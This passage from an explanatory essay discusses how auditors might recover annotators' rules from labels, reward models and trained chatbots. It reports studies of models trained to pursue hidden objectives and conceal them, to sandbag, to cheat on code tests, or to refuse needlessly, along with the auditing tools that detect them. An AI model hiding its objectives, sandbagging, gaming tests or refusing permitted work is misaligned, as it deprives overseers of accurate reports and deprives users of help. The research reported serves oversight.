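Image datasets raise a similar problem because their makers often don't publish the labelling instructions. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022) found that 76% of recent competitions at MICCAI, a medical-imaging conference, did not report theirs. Chang, Ferroni and colleagues (2023), in *Thinking Like an Annotator*, tried and failed to obtain the instructions for three well-known datasets, including COCO, a standard test for object detectors. They built a program to reconstruct instructions from the labelled pictures.

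For each category, the program combines sample pictures with short descriptions and uses each combination to search the dataset. It keeps the combination that best finds other pictures with the same label, then adds more combinations as long as the search improves, up to four. The result is a small illustrated guide to the category.

The guides can show what a label means in practice. In the driving dataset nuImages, the program's examples of the category "pushable pullable object" were mostly garbage bins, so a model trained on these labels may learn a much narrower concept than the name suggests.

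The nuImages instructions are public, so the program's example pictures could be compared with the originals. Nine participants chose which set would better guide them in labelling, and they picked the program's 44% of the time. But both sets came with the original written description, so the experiment did not test whether the program could recover the written rules. One description told annotators to label trucks carrying building materials as trucks, not as construction vehicles. The program could not have conveyed that exception, because it produces no examples of what to leave out.

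Conventions about what to leave unlabelled are hard to recover for the same reason. Waymo's annotators put no box around parked bicycles, so a guide made from its labelled cyclists would include no parked bicycles and would not reveal the rule. An auditor would have to search the rest of each picture for things annotators consistently ignored. Even then, a deliberate omission can look like a mistake. Chang and colleagues mention a dataset whose annotators were told not to label vehicles outside the drivable area. Someone without those instructions could easily count the missing labels as errors.

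### Asking people whether the inferred rule is right

If annotators are still available, an auditor could ask them to confirm a suspected rule. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested something similar with moral dilemmas and films in *From Weights to Words*. They illustrate the difficulty of inferring a rule from choices with a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, but Brown also comes first in the alphabet, and nothing built into a standard preference model rules out that explanation.

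Their method uses a language model to suggest reasons for choosing either option, then condenses them into a few named dimensions, such as "privacy" or "emotional depth". A preference model limited to these dimensions can't use alphabetical order to explain a choice. After 20 choices per person, it predicted held-out choices more accurately than a model with the same number of random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. For films, unnamed dimensions chosen by a standard statistical technique did about as well, so the main advantage of the named ones there was that people could read them.

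Some participants could also confirm or remove the model's guesses about why they had made each choice. This improved accuracy by another 4.5 points for dilemmas but made no significant difference for films. Participants still preferred the film profile that included their corrections and rated its predictions more highly. An annotator's agreement with a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule guided their choices. Testing whether the rule predicts their next choices would be a better check.

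Wojtowicz and colleagues did not run this experiment with chatbot answers, which look harder to summarise. Fifteen named dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between answers, while ten covered about 15% for dilemmas or films.

### Conventions that leave little or no trace

A convention that rarely applies may leave too few examples to detect. If annotators favour a feature 60% of the time, it takes about 200 relevant pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that preference from a coin toss. If only one pair in 1,000 is relevant, the dataset needs about 200,000 pairs. A rule that annotators always follow could be detected with fewer examples, but searching for many rules at once produces false leads. If an auditor tests 400 rules unrelated to the labels, each relevant to ten different pairs, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will match all ten of its labels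 by luck.

Analysis of the labels can also miss rules that depend on the prompt. Movva and colleagues compute their features from the answers alone, because including the prompt did not improve their predictions. This works when the answer shows what the user wanted, as a budget itinerary for Rome does. But without the prompt, nobody can tell whether answers of 95 and 108 words respect the user's word limit, so this method would miss a convention about small overruns. The prompt-specific analysis by Bhalla and colleagues could in principle find such a rule if it came up often enough.

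If a feature never differs within a pair, the labels contain no evidence about it. This missing contrast can be the problem, as it was with OpenAI's refusing chatbot. Counting how often the answers to safe requests included a needless refusal, before anyone rated them, could have exposed the gap.

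## Can the conventions be recovered from the trained model?

Suppose the labels are secret or deleted, and an auditor has only the finished chatbot. The auditor could try to recover three things: what the chatbot does, what training rewarded, and which rule the annotators followed. Current methods often find the behaviour. They sometimes reveal the reward, mostly when the auditor can also examine the reward model or an earlier version of the chatbot. No published study seems to have recovered a real annotation convention from a model alone.

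### Behaviour, reward and rule

A chatbot might give the US suicide hotline number to a user in Nairobi. An auditor can establish this behaviour by posing as users in different countries. It is harder to tell whether the reward model encouraged it, because the behaviour could come from ratings, ordinary web text or example answers. Even an auditor who knew that the reward model gave higher scores to answers with the US number wouldn't know why annotators had preferred those answers. They might have shared a rule, assumed that every user was American, or liked the rest of the answer.

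With enough access, an auditor can sometimes calculate the reward by turning round the exponential formula for RLHF. For two answers *a* and *b* to the same prompt *x*, this gives

*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*) = β × [log(π\*(*a*|*x*)/π₀(*a*|*x*)) − log(π\*(*b*|*x*)/π₀(*b*|*x*))]

The auditor therefore needs the probabilities from before and after training, and also β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose training raised the share of answers with lists from 10% to 86.5%. The odds rose by a factor of 57.7, whose natural logarithm is about 4.05. The reward gap is β times that logarithm. If β was 0.1, the gap was 0.405, and lists won 60% of comparisons. If β was 0.2, the gap was 0.81, and lists won 69%. Without the starting model, the auditor couldn't tell whether training had raised the share at all. Even with the correct gap, the auditor couldn't tell whether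 a fifth of annotators always chose lists or all of them slightly preferred them.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

That calculation works only because the drift penalty makes the chatbot give some second-best answers. How often it gives them shows how much lower they score than the best answer. A system that always takes its best option reveals much less.

Inverse reinforcement learning means working backwards from behaviour to a reward function. Its central problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. One of them gives zero reward for everything, which makes every action equally good.

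Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward leave behaviour as it was. One of these, potential shaping, works like an advance on wages:

*R*₂(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*₁(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here an action *a* leads from situation *s* to situation *s*′, Φ is the size of the early reward attached to a situation, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose a support chatbot earns a point for solving a user's problem. A second reward function could also give it points for asking a clarifying question, then take them back at the next step, adjusted for the delay. Both reward functions produce the same behaviour, but only the second appears to favour asking questions.

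Another change shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose US users who are given the American hotline number reach a counsellor nine times out of ten. One reward function gives 1 point if the user gets through, and another gives 0.9 points whenever the chatbot provides the number. Both average 0.9 in the US, so watching the chatbot with American users could never tell them apart. In Nairobi, where the number doesn't work, the first gives 0 and the second still gives 0.9.

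Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if actions lead to different outcomes in a new setting, a reward inferred in the old one can be wrong by any amount for the affected actions. They assume that a reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that observing a system pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity, provided the system's training also rewards varied behaviour. An auditor can do something similar by asking the hotline question as a user in Nairobi. The chatbot's answer would show how the reward generalised, but not what annotators had in mind when they rated answers for Americans.

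Researchers have tried inverse reinforcement learning on language models. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) extracts reward functions from models trained with RLHF, but finds that different reward functions can explain the same behavior. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) instead estimates a range of plausible rewards and narrows it in stages, so an auditor can at least see how much uncertainty remains.

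The auditor could have learned more from the missing labels than from the trained model. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between short stretches of behaviour determine the reward almost completely, if there are unlimited comparisons and people's errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Optimal behaviour is among the most ambiguous sources of information about the reward that they studied. Deleting the labels can therefore destroy information that the trained model doesn't contain.

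### What people want and how they err

Even an auditor who knew exactly how annotators would choose in every case couldn't infer what the annotators wanted without making assumptions about their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward (what the person wants) and a "planner" (how they turn wants into choices). For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

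The table applies their simplest examples to an annotator who always picks the answer with the American hotline number.

| What the annotator supposedly wants | How the annotator supposedly chooses |
|---|---|
| Answers with the American number | Always picks the best answer |
| Answers without the American number | Always picks the worst answer |
| Nothing in particular | Picks the American number regardless of what they want |

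All three explanations predict every choice correctly, as does the sensible explanation that the annotator wants users to reach help but forgets that some live abroad.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, fails here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour. The three explanations in the table add almost nothing to that information, so they are close to the minimum length. The sensible explanation has to specify both a goal and a particular human error, so it will usually be longer. Reversing both the goal and the planner in an explanation also gives another of about the same length.

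The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. It also applies only to someone who relies on behaviour alone. Auditors know a good deal about people, including that annotators rarely pick the answer they like least, but that knowledge comes from outside the model. An auditor who finds a reward for needless refusals can't tell from the chatbot whether annotators wanted refusals or seldom had a chance to mark one down.

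### An audit with a planted objective

To test auditing methods, researchers need a model whose hidden objective they already know, so Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a chatbot on invented documents that described biases of reward models, then on answers that exploited some of these biases. They also trained it to conceal what it was doing. The chatbot also exploited biases that had appeared only in the documents. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of satisfying reward models, which is a hidden objective in the strong sense, rather than a collection of separate habits.

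Four teams then investigated the chatbot without knowing how it had been trained. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found the objective. Those three could examine the model's internals and training data. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, data searches, and prompts designed to draw out the behaviour. The fourth team could only send the chatbot prompts. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) notes that tens of researcher-hours were not enough for every team to succeed.

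The result shows that auditors can find a hidden objective, but the successful teams had help that an auditor with access only to the chatbot lacks. For example, they could search the training data, which included written descriptions of the biases.

A later experiment on an open copy of this chatbot shows how an auditor can find behaviours without finding the goal that unites them. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a model describe the behaviours it has learned. Across 100 general questions, the copy's answers revealed 16 of its 52 planted biases with the add-on and two without it. None of the answers mentioned that the model was trying to earn high scores from reward models.

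A planted objective may be easier to find than an accidental one, partly because the auditors know it exists and the organisers can tell them whether they are right. Training on a narrow topic also leaves clear traces inside a model, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found. A real annotation convention may affect only a few labels in a large, varied dataset, and no one can confirm the auditor's guess.

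Concealment makes planted objectives harder to find. Marks and colleagues trained their chatbot to hide its objective, whereas ordinary ratings don't reward a chatbot for hiding a habit of using lists. Some accidental habits also appear in almost every answer. A convention like the hotline number, which shows up only with certain users, would probably be rare, weak and unconfirmed, all of which make it harder to recover.

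### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to test auditing methods on more than one planted objective. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to reveal its behaviour when questioned, using either a milder or a tougher method.

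The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, with or without an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An audit succeeded if another language model judged that any guess matched that behaviour. The table gives the success rates for some of the tools.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
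| Conversation, plus having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus writing the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second language model to generate many varied prompts. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary conversation.

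Some tools made the agent perform worse. Models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those leads. When given reports from Petri, the agent questioned the model about a third as often and tested ideas from the reports. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents could have the right evidence and still miss the answer. In one case, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed that the model was cheating on tests of its code.

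Tools that read a model's internals helped mainly with the easiest models, which were trained on documents and given the milder concealment training. For these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs using conversation alone and in eight using a sparse autoencoder.

The agent's success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent identified 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest models but only 22.2% in models that had learned from demonstrations and undergone the tougher concealment training. On the latter, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

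Models learn annotation conventions from examples and verdicts rather than written descriptions, so the models trained on demonstrations are the better comparison, and the headline rate of 58% looks optimistic. However, the agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion through conversation alone, because they appeared in ordinary answers. The behaviours produced by common conventions about tone or format should be similarly easy to spot.

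Later methods have raised the overall success rate only slightly. Shenoy and colleagues report that an agent using their self-description add-on succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for text continuation, so the real lead may be small.

Auditors did worse in a 2025 contest about sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. According to Kocher and colleagues, the auditing team classified only one of five models correctly. When Shenoy and colleagues applied their add-on to two sandbagging models from this contest, 33.0% of the answers described some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not sandbag. An auditor could use that difference to decide which model to examine more closely, but the answers did not identify the specific behaviour.

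### Asking the model

Asking a trained model about its own behaviour can sometimes reveal what it has learned. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky choices, without describing it. The models could then often describe the tendency. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. Without special training, however, such self-reports are often unreliable.

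Shenoy and colleagues tried to make models' descriptions of their own behaviour more reliable. They first trained many versions of one model, each with a known behaviour, such as downplaying fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single add-on, the introspection adapter, to make each version describe its own behaviour correctly. Finally, they attached the adapter to models that had not been used to train it. The method worked better on larger models. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy on new behaviours of familiar kinds rose from 37.7% for the smallest model to 77.3% for the largest.

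Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to answer harmful requests written in code. With the adapter attached, an automated summary of a model's answers about itself identified the missing refusals 57.8% of the time, on average, but the models never mentioned the code. The researchers explain that the names of the codes had appeared only in users' messages, which the models had not been trained to produce. Annotators' reasons are even harder to recover this way, because they usually don't appear in the training text at all. A chatbot might accurately report that it favours lists, but any account of why annotators liked them would be a guess.

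Habits are also harder to bring out if the model had them before the adapter was trained. For two AuditBench behaviours, the adapter correctly described the behaviour in 22% and 26% of answers when the researchers added it to the model after training the adapter, but in only 8% and 10% when the model already had it. Auditors usually face the second case, because the chatbot they receive already has its annotators' conventions built in.

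In all these tests, the researchers had planted the behaviour. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied side effects instead. They collected 213 models that other people had adapted for various tasks and shared on Hugging Face. An AI judge scored each model from 1 to 5 on how far it complied with harmful requests, and the researchers compared each score with that of the model it was adapted from. They then trained adapters to make the models report whether they had become safer or riskier in each of 13 categories.

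The reports generalized to new models and new categories. Accuracy improved when the adapter received the original model's internal signals and the changes made by later training as separate inputs. This is good evidence that self-description can reveal some changes nobody introduced deliberately. But a report that a model has become riskier on cybersecurity doesn't identify the examples that caused the change, let alone the human rule behind them.

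### Searching a reward model for its favourite words

An auditor who has the reward model can examine what training rewarded without going through the chatbot. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten public reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They asked for "the greatest thing ever" in one word and had each model score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer. Models built on Llama 3 scored about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma scored about 256,000. Because they tested every token, the researchers didn't have to guess in advance which words might be interesting.

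One of the smaller models gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope". Its lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words about violence, but also to "blacks", which scored about the same as "killers". Across the models, the researchers found that references to some groups, including gay people, Black people and Jews, scored systematically low.

They suggest that this may be an unintended result of harmlessness training. For example, annotators might have rejected hateful answers that mentioned these groups, and the reward models might have learned to penalise the mention as well as the hatred. If so, a sensible annotation rule produced a reward that no annotator intended. An auditor who assumed the reward matched the rule would wrongly conclude that the annotators were prejudiced.

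Of these studies, this one comes closest to tracing an unplanted reward back to annotators, but the last step is conjecture. The researchers did not check the preference pairs for such answers or retrain a reward model without them. The bias could also have come from the underlying language models' training text, as with the preference for "freedom" or "love" in different reward models.

The search has other weaknesses. Reward models overvalued common words, and their scores depended on whether the question was positive or negative. Models from the same developer could rank words quite differently. One-word answers are unlike most answers that reward models score, although the researchers found similar biases in longer sequences.

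The method doesn't transfer easily to a finished chatbot. Christian and colleagues looked at which words chatbots were most likely to produce in reply and found mostly common ones such as "The" and "A". Auditors therefore need the reward model itself, and at the time of the study no major AI company had released one.

### Comparing a model before and after training

If the auditor has the chatbot and the model it was built from, they can look for what changed between them. Researchers call this model diffing. The simplest version, by Kocher and colleagues, needs only the scores that each model gives to possible next tokens. For a token *v* after a passage *x*, the difference is

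Δ(*v*, *x*) = ℓ₁(*v*, *x*) − ℓ₀(*v*, *x*)

where ℓ₀ is the original model's score and ℓ₁ is the trained model's. The researchers run both models on ordinary web text and note which tokens gained the most at each point. They then count which tokens appear most often in these lists. A model trained on documents about baking might favour "cake" even in a passage about something else.

In models with deliberately planted biases, one pass of this kind found tokens related to about a third of the biases. The method also worked when the researchers diluted the special training data with twice as much ordinary text, which makes changes harder to detect. An auditor could use such a list to decide where to look, without first having to think of the right questions.

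But some of the changes come from accidents in the data. In a model that had learned false facts about baking and programming, the analysis also found a group of words in capital letters, which Kocher and colleagues traced to the headings of the training documents. An auditor without the documents might have mistaken the capitals for a style that someone had rewarded.

Other methods compare the models' internals. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) built a shared dictionary of internal features for two versions of a model, prioritising features that differ between them. In ten test models, it isolated features that caused the trained behaviour and could be used to reduce it. This is stronger evidence than a list of favoured words, because changing the features changed what the model did.

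It is still hard to tell whether a feature came from the later training. Sparse autoencoders can give different features just because researchers ran the model on different text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a way to separate the effects of the text from those of the training. Researchers start with an autoencoder trained on the original model and adjust it in stages, changing the text in one stage and the model in another. They can then see which features appear only when the model changes. This requires the training text, which the auditor may not have.

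An auditor looking for annotation conventions needs to isolate the effect of the ratings, which requires a copy of the model saved just before preference training and another saved just after it. Juzek and Ward compared a Llama text predictor with the finished chatbot, a comparison that can't separate the effect of ratings from that of other training. Some open projects publish the copies an auditor would need, but companies with closed models generally don't.

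### Turning internal activity into text

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses on work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. As of December 2026, the team thinks it is feasible to translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

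*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, which is built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a set of internal numbers into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. When the researchers audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised a test without mentioning it.

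On a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents using these descriptions did better than agents with other tools. They could succeed without access to the model's training data, an advantage the successful teams had in the 2025 audit. But training rewards the descriptions only for helping to rebuild the numbers, not directly for being true, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

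A description can show what a model represents while it writes an answer. For the hotline case, it might show that the chatbot had represented the user's location as Nairobi and still favoured the American number, or that it had represented the user as American. These faults need different repairs, and the answer alone wouldn't show which one had occurred. But even a perfect description of the chatbot's processing wouldn't show what the annotators were thinking years earlier.

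### What access an auditor needs

The table matches the main kinds of access to what an auditor can reasonably hope to learn from each.

| Access | What the auditor can find | What usually remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with the chatbot | Common behaviours, and rare ones the auditor thinks to test | What training rewarded |
| The chatbot's internals | Features behind a behaviour, and sometimes a self-description | Whether ratings caused it |
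| Copies from just before and after preference training | What that training made more or less likely | Which labels were responsible |
| The reward model | What training rewarded | Whether the preference came from annotators or from pretraining |
| Labels, guidelines and the annotators themselves | Evidence of the rule | Reasons that annotators can't state |

An auditor can discover that a chatbot has a problem by talking to it. To attribute the problem to the annotators' ratings, the auditor needs at least the reward model or copies of the chatbot from before and after preference training. To identify the rule the annotators followed, the auditor needs evidence about the annotators themselves, because different rules can produce identical rewards. A regulator that wants to know why a model behaves a certain way should therefore ask for annotation records to be kept, rather than rely on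 reconstructing them later.

Neither study of unplanted effects recovered a convention. Yoshida and colleagues detected changes in behaviour, while Christian and colleagues found biased rewards and suggested a cause. A proper test could extend the design of Balagopalan and colleagues to chatbots. Researchers would train three copies of a small model, each on labels from a different group of annotators. One group would allow slight overruns of a length limit, one would forbid them, and one would have no rule about length. Auditors would receive only the three chatbots and try to work out which rule, if any, each group had followed. The third chatbot would show how often auditors report a rule when the annotators had none.
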